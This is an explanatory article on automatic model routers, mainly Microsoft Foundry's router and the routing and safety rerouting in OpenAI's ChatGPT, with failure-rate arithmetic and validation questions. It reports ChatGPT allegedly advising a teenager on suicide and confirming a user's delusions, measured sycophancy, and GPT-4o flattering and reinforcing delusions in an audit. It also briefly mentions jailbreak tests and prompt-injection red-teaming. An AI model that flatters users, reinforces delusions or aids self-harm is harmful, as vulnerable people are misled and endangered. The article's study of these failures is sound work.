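# Automatic model routers: different AI models behind one product name

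## What a model router does, and what there is to validate

A model router is the part of an AI product that decides which of several models, called candidate models, will answer each request. The candidates may differ in price, speed, how often they make mistakes and what they refuse to do, but the customer uses them all under one product name. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, built GPT-5 this way, with a fast model for most questions, a reasoning model for hard ones, and a router to choose between them. A reasoning model works through intermediate steps before answering, so it is slower and costs more.

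A router makes it harder to rely on test results. Developers, customers and regulators ordinarily test a snapshot, which is one fixed version of a model's weights, the numbers that are set in training and control how the model behaves. The result applies to the product as long as the product is that snapshot. But a router may send the next request to a snapshot that did badly on the test, or that nobody tested. A change to the router can also alter what users receive, even if none of the models change.

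### One request through Microsoft's router

Microsoft publishes a fairly detailed account of the router in Foundry, its cloud service for building AI applications. When a customer types a question into a company's support assistant built on Foundry, the company's software sends the question to a single address. According to Microsoft, the router then analyses the company's standing instructions for the assistant, the customer's message, the earlier turns of the conversation, and the definitions of any tools the model may call. It uses these to estimate how demanding the request is and which candidate model would handle it best. It forwards the request to that model, and the answer includes a field that names the model.

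Which model counts as "best" depends on a setting. In the default mode, Balanced, the router picks the cheapest model whose expected quality on that prompt is within a small margin of the top one (Microsoft gives the example of 1% to 2%). Cost mode widens the margin to about 5% or 6%, and Quality mode ignores price. Two companies with the same candidate models but different settings can therefore have the same question sent to different models. The router reads only text, so a photograph attached to the question doesn't affect the choice. The candidates also differ in context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once, so a very long prompt succeeds only if the router happens to pick a model with room for it.

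The field with the model's name goes to the company's software, and the company decides whether to show it to its customers. GitHub, a Microsoft subsidiary, shows users of its coding assistant Copilot which model answered, but not why. GitHub's *About Copilot auto model selection* explains that users can hover over a response in the chat window to see which model wrote it.

Foundry's router chooses a model before any model has answered, while other designs wait for a first answer. *Dynamic Model Routing and Cascading for Efficient LLM Inference* (Moslem and Kelleher, 2026), a survey of the field, distinguishes routing in the narrow sense, a single decision per request, from cascading, in which a small model answers first and a larger one takes over if the answer looks inadequate. Products often combine the two. The survey also covers systems that keep adapting to user feedback after release,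 so how they choose models changes with use. OpenAI describes GPT-5's router as continuously trained in this way.

### Other reasons to switch models

Capability routing chooses a model by the difficulty, cost or tool needs of a request. Providers also switch models for reasons unrelated to difficulty. Safety rerouting sends a request to another model because the system classifies its content as sensitive or risky. The system usually does this with a safety classifier, a smaller model that flags requests or outputs in set risk categories. A fallback is an answer from a second model when the first is blocked, over its usage limit or unavailable. Foundry turns on fallbacks for outages by default, and GPT-5 launched with "mini" models that took over once a user reached a limit. One event can be both a safety rerouting and a fallback, as when a classifier blocks Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and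 a weaker model replies instead.

For anyone gathering evidence, the triggers matter more than the labels. Difficulty and risk are properties of the request or the conversation around it, so a tester can probe them by varying the request. Usage limits and outages are external to the request, so the same prompt can reach the strong model at nine in the morning and a smaller model from the same family at noon. A tester who sends a few hundred prompts from a fresh account on a quiet day may never reach the smaller model.

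The fallback rate is the share of requests, tasks or sessions in which a fallback occurs, and it is hard to interpret without knowing which. If each request has an independent 5% chance of triggering a fallback, about 64% of twenty-request sessions will contain at least one.

The routing policy consists of the router or classifier, its thresholds, the candidate models, the usage limits and the order of fallbacks.

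The word "router" also has an older, different use in AI. Many large language models are mixtures of experts, in which each layer contains many small sub-networks, called experts, and a router that activates a few of them for each token (a word or piece of a word). Yoon, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined four such models in *When Are Experts Misrouted?* In one of them, Qwen3-30B-A3B, the router in each of the 48 layers picks 8 of 128 experts for each token. No expert could answer a request alone, and the router's parameters are part of the model's weights. Yoon and colleagues retrained only the last layer's router, which holds less than 0.001% of all parameters, and this changed the model's results on competition mathematics. It also produced a new snapshot, which anyone comparing the two files could detect. A model router, however, is separate from the models it chooses between, so its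 policy can change while every model file stays identical. One product can use both kinds of routing, since Foundry's candidates include mixture-of-experts models.

### Why providers route

The first motive for routing was to save money. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *FrugalGPT*, compared the prices of 12 commercial models in March 2023 and found that ten million tokens of input cost $0.20 with the small model GPT-J and $30 with GPT-4. They proposed a cascade, which asks the cheapest model first. A small scoring model rates the answer's reliability between 0 and 1, and the question goes to the next model only if the score falls below a threshold. In their main case, the models had to predict the direction of the gold price from a news headline. The system accepted GPT-J's answer if it scored above 0.96. Otherwise it tried a second cheap model, J1-L, and accepted that answer if it scored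 above 0.37. GPT-4 handled the rest. The cascade cost 80% less than GPT-4 alone and was 1.5% more accurate. It could outperform GPT-4 because the models made different mistakes. On about 6% of the headlines, GPT-4 was wrong where a given cheaper model was right. The scoring model had learned from headlines of the same kind, which favoured the cascade, so the result is weak evidence about open-ended conversation.

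In *RouteLLM*, Ong, Almahairi and colleagues (2024) avoided the repeated calls by training a router to choose in advance between a strong model and a weak one. They used GPT-4 and Mixtral 8x7B, whose prices they put at $24.70 and $0.24 per million tokens. They started from about 65,000 votes on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare the answers of two anonymous models. The router learned from these votes to estimate the probability that the strong model would give the better answer to a new question. The strong model gets the question if the estimate reaches a threshold, and otherwise the weak one does. The operator can save money by raising the threshold, which sends more questions to the weak model and requires no retraining.

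Routing has since spread to agents, programs in which a model works through a long task by calling tools and reading the results. In *AI agents are changing how companies choose*, a news article from August 2026, Shivam gives the example of a coding agent that uses a strong model to understand a codebase, a smaller one to make the edits, and the strong one again only if the tests fail in a confusing way. The chip company NVIDIA claims that its routing software, Switchyard, matched the accuracy of a leading model at roughly a third of the cost of running Claude Opus 4.8 throughout. Shivam points out that this figure comes from NVIDIA's internal benchmarks and that repeated failures by a cheap model can use up the saving.

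Besides saving money, a router can lower the average delay by sending easy requests to small models, which answer faster. Availability can also be reason enough to route requests. In December 2025, GitHub described Copilot's "Auto" setting as choosing among models by which of them had capacity at that moment (GitHub, 2025). Another motive is to reduce risk, and Moslem and Kelleher note that some cascades exist partly to apply safety measures to a model's inputs and outputs.

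### The failure rate of a routed product

Let x stand for a request and m for a candidate model. Write p(m | x) for the chance that the routing policy gives request x to model m, and f(m, x) for the chance that m fails on x, whatever the tester has decided to count as failure: a wrong answer, say, or a harmful one. The failure rate of the product is then

**F = average over requests x of [ Σₘ p(m | x) · f(m, x) ]**

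where the sum runs over the candidate models and the average over the requests that users send. This is the quantity that Jitkrittum, Narasimhan and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Model Routing for Efficient LLM Inference*, set out to minimise, except that their router picks one model outright, so that each p is 0 or 1, and that they allow any measure of loss in place of failure. They minimise it under a ceiling on average cost. The best possible rule, they show, gives each request to the model with the lowest sum of expected loss and λ times cost, where λ is a number that expresses how much the provider cares about cost. A provider that wants to spend less need only raise λ.

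In an invented example, model A fails on 1% of requests and model B on 6%, regardless of the type of request. The router sends 30% of requests to A and the rest to B, so the product's failure rate is 0.3 × 1% + 0.7 × 6% = 4.5%. If the provider then cuts A's share to 10% to save money, the failure rate rises to 0.1 × 1% + 0.9 × 6% = 5.5%. Failures increase by more than a fifth although neither model's weights have changed, and retesting A and B separately would show no difference.

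The sum is that simple only because each model in the example fails equally often on every request. Weighting the models' separate scores by their shares of traffic also works if the choice of model doesn't depend on the request, as when a provider splits traffic at random, a method that Jitkrittum and colleagues describe as a strong baseline. But routers are built to choose based on the request. Suppose the overall failure rates are still 1% for A and 6% for B, and A still gets 10% of traffic, but all the failures fall on the one request in ten that is hard. A fails on 10% of the hard requests and B on 60%. If the router sends exactly the hard requests to A, the product's failure rate is 1%. If it sends A only easy requests, B gets every hard one and the rate is 6%. The weighted average of the two scores is 5.5% in both cases, which is too high in the first and too low in the second.

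Ong and colleagues measured this effect with two real models, GPT-4 and Mixtral, whose separate scores were the same whichever router was used. On MT Bench, a set of open-ended questions, a random router had to send about 49% of requests to GPT-4 to recover half of the quality gap between the two models. Their best trained router had to send only 13.4%, while one of their weaker routers had to send 78%, which is worse than routing at random.

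F also depends on the mix of requests, because it is an average over them. One router that Ong and colleagues trained only on Chatbot Arena votes had to send just 25% of calls to GPT-4 to get the same result on MT Bench. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, it had to send 54%, slightly more than the random router. They attributed the difference to how little the mathematics problems resembled the training questions.

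A tester can avoid the averaging problem by running the test through the whole product, router included. This produces a blended score, based on answers from more than one model, that accounts for which model handled each request. But the score is specific to the test's mix of requests and to the routing policy at the time, which the provider may change the next day.

### Which configuration did the evidence come from?

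Providers do change the set of candidate models, and the product's name doesn't reliably show when. In December 2025, Microsoft described the 18 models behind version 2025-11-18 of its Foundry router as a fixed set that only a newer version could enlarge. By June 2026, Microsoft had reversed this rule and was adding models to that version without changing its identifier, and the list had reached 28. A later catalogue page, Microsoft's *model-router*, lists 43 models under the same date-stamped name, including only 14 of the original 18. Two older versions did not change, so a provider can offer a fixed set of candidates.

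InfoQ's *Foundry Model Router Expands from Two Regions to 28* (2026) describes one of these changes, which reached customers that August. Customers on the default settings gained the GPT-5.6 models as candidates and lost four older models without doing anything, and the version number stayed the same. The announcement gave no measurements of accuracy, cost or delay. The cloud engineer Christos Panagiotidis told customers that "API stability and behavioral stability are different things." An API is the interface through which a customer's software calls the service. Customers can opt out by listing the models they accept, and Foundry then uses new models only if the customer adds them to the list.

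Copilot's "Auto" setting changed a different part of its routing policy. In December it chose models by availability. GitHub's *Auto model selection now routes based on your task in VS Code* (2026) announced in May that the setting had begun to consider the task. GitHub said its own evaluations had found more efficient token use and no loss of quality. Tests of the individual models could not have supported this claim, because it is about the routing policy.

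Tests of a routed product are run on a specific combination of models, routing policy and settings, called here the validated configuration. A provider could tie its claim to only part of that configuration. A claim about one model snapshot is the easiest to keep true, because the weights can stay unchanged for years, and Microsoft itself recommends that customers who need the same model every time bypass the router. Developers often report test results for each model separately in a system card, the document that describes a released model's tests and safeguards. A claim about the whole set of candidates covers every model that might answer, but it leaves a wide range of possible failure rates for the product. If model A fails on 1% of requests and model B on 6%, and nothing else is known, the routed product could fail on anything from 0% to 7%, depending on whether the router tends to pick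 the right model when only one of them would fail.

A validation claim that includes the routing policy and its date describes what users received. It also expires soonest, because it no longer holds once the provider adds a candidate model or changes a threshold. If the router learns continuously, it is hard to say what the date would refer to. Medical regulators face a similar difficulty when they ask whether an algorithm is "locked". A provider that calls a routed product validated could therefore mean that it validated a snapshot, a set of snapshots, or that set together with a dated routing policy.

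## GPT-5's router in ChatGPT

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 and made it the default for everyone logged in to ChatGPT. Until then, paying users had picked from a menu of models such as GPT-4o, o3 and o4-mini. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* presented GPT-5 as "a single auto-switching system" that would make the menu largely unnecessary. Over the following fifteen months, OpenAI changed when the system switched, for which users, and between which models, and it made several of these changes without releasing a new model.

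### The design of August 2025

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) calls the fast model gpt-5-main and the reasoning model gpt-5-thinking. The router chose between them based on the type of conversation, its complexity, the need for tools such as web search, and the user's explicit intent, so a user could influence the choice by writing "think hard about this". A "mini" version of each model took over when a user reached the usage limits, so the name GPT-5 covered at least four models in ChatGPT.

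Only paying users could still select GPT-5 Thinking from a menu. Developers using OpenAI's API chose gpt-5-thinking or one of its smaller versions by name. Researchers who tested gpt-5-thinking through the API were testing a model that most free ChatGPT users rarely used.

OpenAI also wrote that it trained the router continuously on "real signals": when users switched models, which responses they preferred, and measured correctness. So the chance that a given request reaches gpt-5-thinking, p(m | x) in the failure-rate formula, could change from week to week without a new model, name or system card.

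The three training signals can also conflict. When a user gets tired of waiting and switches to the fast model, the router may be trained to send similar questions there, even if the slower answer would have been right. Preferences have a related weakness, because people can prefer a medical or legal answer without being able to judge whether it is correct. Correctness is the signal closest to what a validation study measures, but it is only available for questions whose answers someone can check. OpenAI's description does not rank the three signals, so outsiders can't tell which would most influence the router when they conflict.

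### Test results for each model

In the system card, OpenAI compared gpt-5-main with GPT-4o and gpt-5-thinking with o3, the models they replaced. The table gives some of the results. HealthBench Hard is a set of difficult health conversations, and SimpleQA is a set of short factual questions, which the models answered without web access. The last row gives the share of unsafe answers to jailbreaks (prompts that try to get around a model's refusals) about non-violent crime.

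| Test | GPT-4o | gpt-5-main | o3 | gpt-5-thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench Hard, score | 0.0% | 25.5% | 31.6% | 46.2% |
| SimpleQA, correct answers | 44% | 46% | 54% | 55% |
| SimpleQA, hallucination rate | 52% | 47% | 46% | 40% |
| Jailbreaks, unsafe answers | 6.3% | 6.6% | 1.5% | 0.5% |

Each new model is better than its predecessor on nearly every row, though gpt-5-main is slightly worse than GPT-4o on the jailbreaks. But gpt-5-main is worse than o3 on all four rows. By these measures, a subscriber who had used o3 for everything would have moved to a weaker model if the router now sent their questions to gpt-5-main. Comparing each model only with its official predecessor doesn't show this, because it assumes that people move from their old model to its official successor.

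The drop in quality after a user reaches a usage limit is also hard to express in one number. On HealthBench Hard, gpt-5-thinking-mini scored 40.3%, not far below the 46.2% of the full gpt-5-thinking and well above gpt-5-main. On SimpleQA it answered only 22% of questions correctly, compared with 55% for the full model, though it also gave fewer wrong answers because it declined to answer more often. A user who fell back from gpt-5-thinking to its mini version might notice the change much more when asking for names and dates than when asking about symptoms.

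OpenAI also had more evidence about the reasoning model, gpt-5-thinking, than about the model to which the router sent most questions. The deception tests, which check whether a model misrepresents what it has done, compared gpt-5-thinking with o3. Outside testing also focused on gpt-5-thinking, and more than 400 testers and experts spent over 5,000 hours on this work. In one exercise, 25 specialists from defence, intelligence and law enforcement tried to get help with planning violent attacks. They compared answers from gpt-5-thinking and o3 without knowing which was which, and rated gpt-5-thinking safer 65% of the time.

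OpenAI reported testing the system end to end in ChatGPT. Two outside groups also spent two weeks attacking ChatGPT's connectors (links to services such as email) with prompt injections, which are malicious instructions hidden in material that a model reads. They reported 47 findings, of which 10 were notable, and OpenAI updated its safeguards before release. This testing examined the defences around the models, which matter whichever model answers, but it provides little evidence of how often the router chose well.

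OpenAI also measured sycophancy, or excessive agreement and flattery, on real traffic. In early trials, it was 69% less common with gpt-5-main than with GPT-4o among free users, and 75% less common among paid users. Both groups used the same new model. The difference between them may come from what they ask, in which case the results for even a single fixed model depend on who is using it.

### Launch day

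The router broke on its first day. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote on X on 8 August that the "autoswitcher" had been out of action for much of the previous day, which made GPT-5 seem "way dumber". He added that OpenAI was adjusting the decision boundary, which determines whether a request goes to the fast model or the reasoning model, and would make it clearer which model was answering. He didn't say where requests went during the fault, but presumably hard questions went to gpt-5-main instead of gpt-5-thinking.

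Altman said that OpenAI had repaired GPT-5's router and was moving its threshold. Someone who tried GPT-5 on the Thursday of the launch and again on Saturday could easily have concluded that the model itself had improved. The scores in the system card applied to the individual models on both days, so they could not have revealed the router's fault. Users who noticed poor answers had no good way to tell whether the cause was a weak model or a broken router.

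OpenAI quickly restored manual choice, adding "Auto", "Fast" and "Thinking" options on 12 August. It said most users would want Auto. GPT-4o returned to the menu for all paying users, and a setting brought back o3 and several other models. Choosing "Thinking" bypassed the router's judgement of difficulty, but ChatGPT still moved Plus subscribers to GPT-5 Thinking mini after 3,000 GPT-5 Thinking messages in a week.

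The technology news site The Decoder reported that some users had found the routing opaque and unreliable, and that some suspected OpenAI of using it to send expensive requests to cheaper models. OpenAI's usage figures show that reasoning became more common after the launch, which is evidence against that suspicion for the average user. However, heavy users of o3 could still have lost access to reasoning while everyone else gained it.

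### From 1% to 7%

Shortly after the launch, Altman posted on X that the share of users who used a reasoning model on a given day had risen from under 1% to 7% among free users and from 7% to 24% among Plus subscribers. These percentages also appear in The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits*. The share of requests sent to reasoning models was probably lower, because a person who asked ten questions and had one of them sent to gpt-5-thinking still counted as a reasoning-model user for that day.

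The HealthBench Hard scores give a rough idea of what such a shift is worth. Suppose that the percentages were shares of requests, and that the router picked requests for gpt-5-thinking without regard to difficulty. The mean score for free users would then be:

- at 1% reasoning use: 0.99 × 25.5% + 0.01 × 46.2% = 25.7%
- at 7% reasoning use: 0.93 × 25.5% + 0.07 × 46.2% = 26.9%

A sevenfold increase in reasoning adds 1.2 percentage points to the mean score. At 24%, the new figure for Plus subscribers, the mean would be 30.5%, still below o3's 31.6%. On these assumptions, the 46.2% that OpenAI called the state of the art is close to the best case in ChatGPT, and most users would have been much nearer to gpt-5-main's score.

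A working router would take difficulty into account. The mean would be 28.4% if the 7% of requests it selected gained twice as much from reasoning as the average request, and 25.5% if they gained nothing. Applying the 7% to HealthBench Hard is also a problem, because the figure describes ordinary use of ChatGPT, much of which is easy, whereas every question in the benchmark is difficult. A good router might send half of them to gpt-5-thinking, which would put the mean at about 36% even if it chose that half at random. The real figure could only come from running the benchmark on ChatGPT with its router on.

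### The rollback for free users

On 11 December 2025, the day it released GPT-5.2, OpenAI removed automatic switching to the reasoning model for users on the Free and low-cost Go plans. From then on, they got GPT-5.2 Instant, the fast model, unless they selected Thinking from a menu. OpenAI said in the release note that the change was "to maximize choice".

WIRED reported a different reason, according to The Decoder. A source familiar with the matter told the magazine that the router had reduced the number of daily active users, because reasoning models can take minutes to answer a complex question. OpenAI told WIRED that, according to user feedback, people on these plans preferred the standard chat experience, and that it might bring the router back for free users once the technology had improved. The Decoder pointed to cost as another factor.

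These accounts are compatible, because people who dislike waiting will complain in surveys and also use the product less. The appeal to choice is the least convincing part, because OpenAI could have kept the router and given free users a manual option, as it had done for paying users since August. The claim about daily use comes from a single unnamed source, though. If that claim is right, OpenAI judged the routing policy by how often people came back to ChatGPT. A router can do badly on that measure even when it sends the right questions to the better model.

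It is hard to tell how the rollback affected the quality of answers, because free users got a new fast model and lost automatic access to the reasoning model on the same day. If their answers to hard questions became worse, they could reasonably have blamed GPT-5.2. According to the release note, GPT-5.2 Thinking was better at spreadsheets, coding, long-document summaries and step-by-step mathematics, but free users would now see those gains only if they knew to ask for that model. The rollback also ended the router's forwarding of conversations that showed signs of psychological distress.

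### Changes for paying users in early 2026

Plus and Pro subscribers kept the router, but even those who avoided it by choosing a model and setting themselves didn't always get the same amount of reasoning. On 10 January 2026, OpenAI shortened the time that GPT-5.2 Thinking spent on a question at its Standard and Light settings, because it had observed that users preferred faster responses. The change accidentally shortened the Extended setting as well. OpenAI restored Extended on 4 February and explained the mistake in its release notes. It added that it periodically adjusts default thinking times based on experiments, so results from a test of GPT-5.2 Thinking at Standard need to include the date of the test.

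OpenAI updated the fallback models, which users get after reaching their usage limits, later than the main models. GPT-5.3 Instant arrived on 3 March, but the fallback remained GPT-5 Instant Mini until 9 April, although OpenAI had retired GPT-5 Instant from ChatGPT in February. After GPT-5.5 Instant became the default on 5 May, the fallback remained GPT-5.3 Instant Mini until 6 July. OpenAI left the fallback models out of the menu, so a person could test one in ChatGPT only after using up the allowance. For Plus subscribers in June, that meant sending 160 messages within three hours.

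Meanwhile the router became less prominent. In March OpenAI replaced the Auto option with a setting called "Auto-switch to Thinking", which let Instant pass a question to the reasoning model. According to OpenAI's June help page *GPT-5.5 in ChatGPT*, ChatGPT always showed a trace of the reasoning when a user selected Thinking by hand, but might not show one when Instant switched automatically and the reasoning was brief. The user could then receive an answer from the reasoning model without any visible sign of the switch.

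According to the help page, subscribers got a context window of at least 256,000 tokens with GPT-5.5 Thinking only when they selected it manually. Instant had 32,000 tokens on the Plus plan. A long contract might therefore fit when the user chose Thinking but not when ChatGPT switched to it automatically. A test of GPT-5.5 Thinking would have to specify whether the tester selected the model or ChatGPT switched to it.

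### Did the single model arrive?

In the August 2025 system card, OpenAI said it planned to merge GPT-5's abilities into a single model "in the near future". It took the first step in November 2025 with GPT-5.1 Instant, a fast model that could do some light reasoning on harder questions. A router still chose between GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking.

OpenAI took the larger step a year later, on 6 August 2026, when it announced in *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* that one model now gave Plus and Pro subscribers both instant answers and slower, reasoned ones. Subscribers used a slider to set how much the model would think. OpenAI wanted higher effort to feel like the same model taking more time, without the change of tone that came with switching models.

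The announcement included an internal test on financial, medical and legal questions. Responses with at least one factual error were about 68% less common with GPT-5.6 Sol than with GPT-5.5 Instant. This likely overstates the improvement over what users had before if they had left automatic switching on, because GPT-5.5 Thinking had been answering some of their harder questions.

On 14 September 2026, OpenAI retired automatic switching from Instant to Thinking for Plus and Pro. By October, OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*, the successor to the June help page, said that writing "think harder" would not move these subscribers to a higher level. In August 2025, OpenAI had given a similar phrase as an example of what the router responded to. ChatGPT could still switch automatically for safety.

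The table covers text conversations as of late November 2026 and is based on the release notes and a later version of OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*.

| Plan | Automatic switch to more reasoning | Main models |
|---|---|---|
| Free, Go | Removed in December 2025; users can press a "Think" button | GPT-5.6 Luna or GPT-6 Luna (OpenAI's pages disagree) |
| Plus | Retired in September 2026; users set a slider | GPT-6 Sol, with GPT-6.2 arriving |
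| Pro | Retired in September 2026; users set a slider | As Plus, and GPT-6 Pro for the hardest tasks |
| Business | Available through a setting called "Higher intelligence" | GPT-6 Sol, with GPT-6.2 arriving, and GPT-6 Pro |

The table doesn't fully cover Enterprise customers, because some still had the older menu and their administrators control which models they can use. In October, OpenAI referred these customers to a separate page about automatic switching, which suggests that some form of it continued for them.

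So Plus and Pro users did get the single model, in that GPT-6 Sol now covers what gpt-5-main and gpt-5-thinking used to divide between them. With GPT-6 selected, it handles every level from Instant to Extra High. The automatic setting in Business therefore changes only how long GPT-6 Sol thinks. Testers no longer have to ask which weights produced an answer at those levels, but a model that does well at Extra High may still do badly at Instant. Choosing the level automatically can therefore change the failure rate, just as choosing the model automatically can.

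ChatGPT still switches between models in other cases. When a subscriber on the $200 Pro plan reaches the weekly limit for GPT-6 Pro, which runs on OpenAI's flagship model GPT-6 Astra, ChatGPT automatically moves them to GPT-5.6 Thinking, an earlier-generation model, at the Medium level. Voice mode also still routes by capability. Since September, the model that handles the spoken conversation has been able to call on GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra when it needs to search or reason through a harder question.

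The names are no more reliable than they were. The GPT-5.6 Sol that OpenAI introduced for conversations in August was a different version from the GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, its coding tool, and in Work, its agent for longer tasks. The release note of 7 October lists the model for free users as GPT-6 Luna, but seven weeks later the help page still listed it as GPT-5.6 Luna. Many paying users had chosen an option called "Latest". On 21 November, OpenAI's help page still said that ordinary conversations would keep their existing models. Within a week, "Latest" had begun to mean GPT-6.2 for users whose menu included it, without their having to select anything.

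## ChatGPT's rerouting of sensitive conversations

In September 2026, OpenAI stopped switching models automatically by difficulty for Plus and Pro subscribers, but it kept safety rerouting, which it had introduced a year earlier. Safety rerouting sends sensitive conversations to another model, even if the user picked a model by hand. OpenAI justifies this by saying that the replacement model gives a safer answer.

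### The announcement of September 2025

On 26 August 2025, the family of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide in April, sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had advised him on how to kill himself (Arshad, *Lawyers for parents who claim ChatGPT encouraged their son to kill himself*, 2025). Their claims include wrongful death, product liability and negligence (Bloomberg Government, *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*, 2025). A few days later, the press reported that Stein-Erik Soelberg, a man with a history of mental illness, had killed his mother and then himself in August. He had allegedly used ChatGPT to confirm his belief in a conspiracy against him (The American Bazaar).

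On the day the Raine lawsuit was filed, OpenAI admitted that its safeguards could weaken in long conversations. ChatGPT might point to a crisis line when someone first mentioned suicide but, many messages later, give an answer that broke its own rules. OpenAI also said in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) that its classifiers sometimes underestimated how serious a message was.

OpenAI announced the plan to reroute conversations on 2 September, in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025). It said a reasoning model such as GPT-5-thinking would soon answer in some cases, for example when a user seemed to be in acute distress, "regardless of which model a person first selected". It argued that its reasoning models follow safety guidelines more consistently and are harder to manipulate. The GPT-5 system card supports the claim about manipulation, since gpt-5-thinking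 gave far fewer unsafe answers to jailbreaks than gpt-5-main. But resistance to jailbreaks is only indirect evidence of how a model answers someone in acute distress.

### What users noticed

On the last weekend of September, some users noticed that another model was answering messages they had sent to GPT-4o. DigitPatrox's *OpenAI is routing GPT-4o to safety models when it detects harmful activities* identifies the other model as gpt-5-chat-safety, which OpenAI had not announced.

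Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, wrote on X that OpenAI had started testing a safety routing system (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). He said that when a conversation touched on "sensitive and emotional topics", ChatGPT might switch temporarily to a reasoning model or to a GPT-5 model designed for such conversations. The system decided separately for each message, and ChatGPT would say which model was active if the user asked. Turley also wrote that one purpose of the test was to learn from real-world use "before a wider rollout" (BusinessGhana, *OpenAI rolls out safety routing system parental controls on ChatGPT*).

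This scope is broader than the one announced at the beginning of the month, as The Decoder pointed out. A topic can be sensitive or emotional without the user being in acute distress, as when someone describes a funeral from years ago or writes a love scene. The two statements don't strictly contradict each other, because OpenAI had offered acute distress only as an example. Still, readers of the first announcement would have expected reroutes to be rare and a reasoning model to answer.

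The most detailed evidence about what triggered the switch comes from a user. In *Analysis of a Previously Undisclosed Safety Router in OpenAI's GPT Models*, Lex (2025) examined 48 exchanges with ChatGPT, using the technical data that accompanied each answer. In some exchanges, this data listed gpt-5-chat-safety as the responding model. One rerouted message was only a pleased remark addressed to "Nexus", the user's name for the chatbot's persona. A plain request to condense the last reply stayed with GPT-5, while a similar request that opened with praise for Nexus went to gpt-5-chat-safety.

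If the data is genuine, it shows that ChatGPT rerouted at least some messages with no visible sign of distress. It doesn't show how often this happened across ChatGPT, because the exchanges come from one user who talked to a persona. Lex presents the paired requests as an A/B test, but they came at different points in a conversation, and the router may have reacted to earlier messages. The messages had gone to GPT-5's automatic setting, so they aren't direct evidence about GPT-4o. Lex also used an AI model, DeepSeek V3.1, to parse the data. The data field gives only a model name, so it is unclear whether gpt-5-chat-safety had its own weights or was an existing GPT-5 model with different instructions.

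Turley's promise of disclosure also has a gap. A user has to suspect a switch before asking about it. The system chooses a model for each message, including that question, so the model the user selected may answer and truthfully name itself without revealing the earlier switch.

### A new destination in October

OpenAI changed the rerouting within a week of Turley's statement. On 3 October it updated GPT-5 Instant, the default fast model, to recognise distress better and to calm conversations. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, GPT-5 Instant now did "just as well as GPT-5 Thinking" on messages showing distress. OpenAI therefore began sending these messages to GPT-5 Instant, which answers faster, when the user had selected the automatic setting or a non-reasoning model such as GPT-4o.

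GPT-4o users who wrote about the same crisis on 1 October and again a week later could therefore have received answers from two different models without choosing either. The claim that the two perform equally well came without figures and covered only conversations about distress. On SimpleQA, a test of factual questions, the updated GPT-5 Instant answered 44% correctly and 52% incorrectly. In the original system card, gpt-5-thinking answered 55% correctly and 40% incorrectly. Someone in distress who asks whether two medicines are safe together needs a kind reply that is also correct, and the updated GPT-5 Instant may have been less likely to get the facts right.

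### How OpenAI measured the 65–80% reduction

On 27 October, OpenAI announced that its work with more than 170 mental health experts had reduced undesired responses by 65% to 80%. It described the measurements in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) and gave more test scores in *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025). The figures come from three kinds of comparison.

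| Subject of the conversation | Fewer undesired responses than August's GPT-5, in real traffic | Fewer undesired responses than GPT-4o, as rated by clinicians | Acceptable responses in automated tests, August and October GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar emergencies | 65% | 39% (n = 677) | 27% and 92% |
| Self-harm and suicide | 65% | 52% (n = 630) | 77% and 91% |
| Emotional reliance on AI | about 80% | 42% (n = 507) | 50% and 97% |

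The headline range comes from the first column. OpenAI wrote guides that define desired and undesired behaviour in sensitive conversations, then used real ChatGPT traffic to estimate how often responses failed to meet them. The baseline was the 15 August version of GPT-5. Outside experts reviewed the definitions, but OpenAI made the estimates itself, using data that nobody outside the company can inspect.

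The update looks even better in automated tests. On the mental health test, unacceptable responses fell from about 73% to 7%, a 90% reduction, compared with 65% in real traffic. This is partly because OpenAI built the new tests for mental health and emotional reliance around cases that its existing models handled badly. Almost any different model would have improved on the old one in those cases, just as students who resit only the questions they failed tend to do better. OpenAI does warn that error rates on these tests don't represent average use.

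The clinicians' ratings are the most independent of the three, and they show the smallest improvement. In August, OpenAI had reported that GPT-5 gave over 25% fewer non-ideal responses than GPT-4o in mental health emergencies. A further 65% reduction would bring the total to 1 − 0.75 × 0.35, or about 74%. The clinicians found a 39% reduction in the most comparable category. They were rating difficult conversations, so the two figures needn't agree, but the lower one is probably the better guide to hard cases. Any two clinicians agreed on whether a response was desirable only 71% to 77% of the time. They also belonged to OpenAI's network of physicians, and some members of that network had written ideal answers for the company, so some of the clinicians may have been rating a model trained on their own advice.

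### How much of this was due to routing?

Most of these figures measure improvements in the default model. The addendum's tables compare the 15 August and 3 October versions of GPT-5 Instant, without a router. OpenAI also attributes the reductions for mental health and emotional reliance to the model update. Its 65% figure for self-harm, however, combines the effects of "additional safeguards and the improved model". Those safeguards may include rerouting, which the post lists among the recent changes, but the figure can't be broken down to show how much rerouting contributed. No published test appears to isolate the effect of routing.

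The clinicians' comparison with GPT-4o comes closest, since it indicates how much the response to a message might improve when the message moves from GPT-4o to the new GPT-5. The overall benefit to GPT-4o users also depends on how many of the dangerous messages the router caught. Suppose the 52% reduction for self-harm conversations applied to every message it moved. Undesired responses would then fall by 26% if the router caught half of the messages that GPT-4o would have answered badly, and by 47% if it caught nine in ten. OpenAI has the data to replace these guesses. It could sample flagged and unflagged messages sent to GPT-4o, generate an answer to each from both models, and have clinicians rate the answers without knowing which model wrote them.

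In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, an audit led by researchers at Princeton University, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) had an AI model play a user with delusional or conspiratorial ideas in 20-turn conversations. GPT-4o referred this user to outside help 40 times as often in ChatGPT as through the API. Through the API, it also scored nearly twice as high on bad behaviour such as flattery and reinforcing delusions. Rerouting some ChatGPT messages to GPT-5 would produce differences in this direction, but a different system prompt or a moderation filter could too, and comparing the two interfaces can't distinguish these causes.

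### Consent and notice

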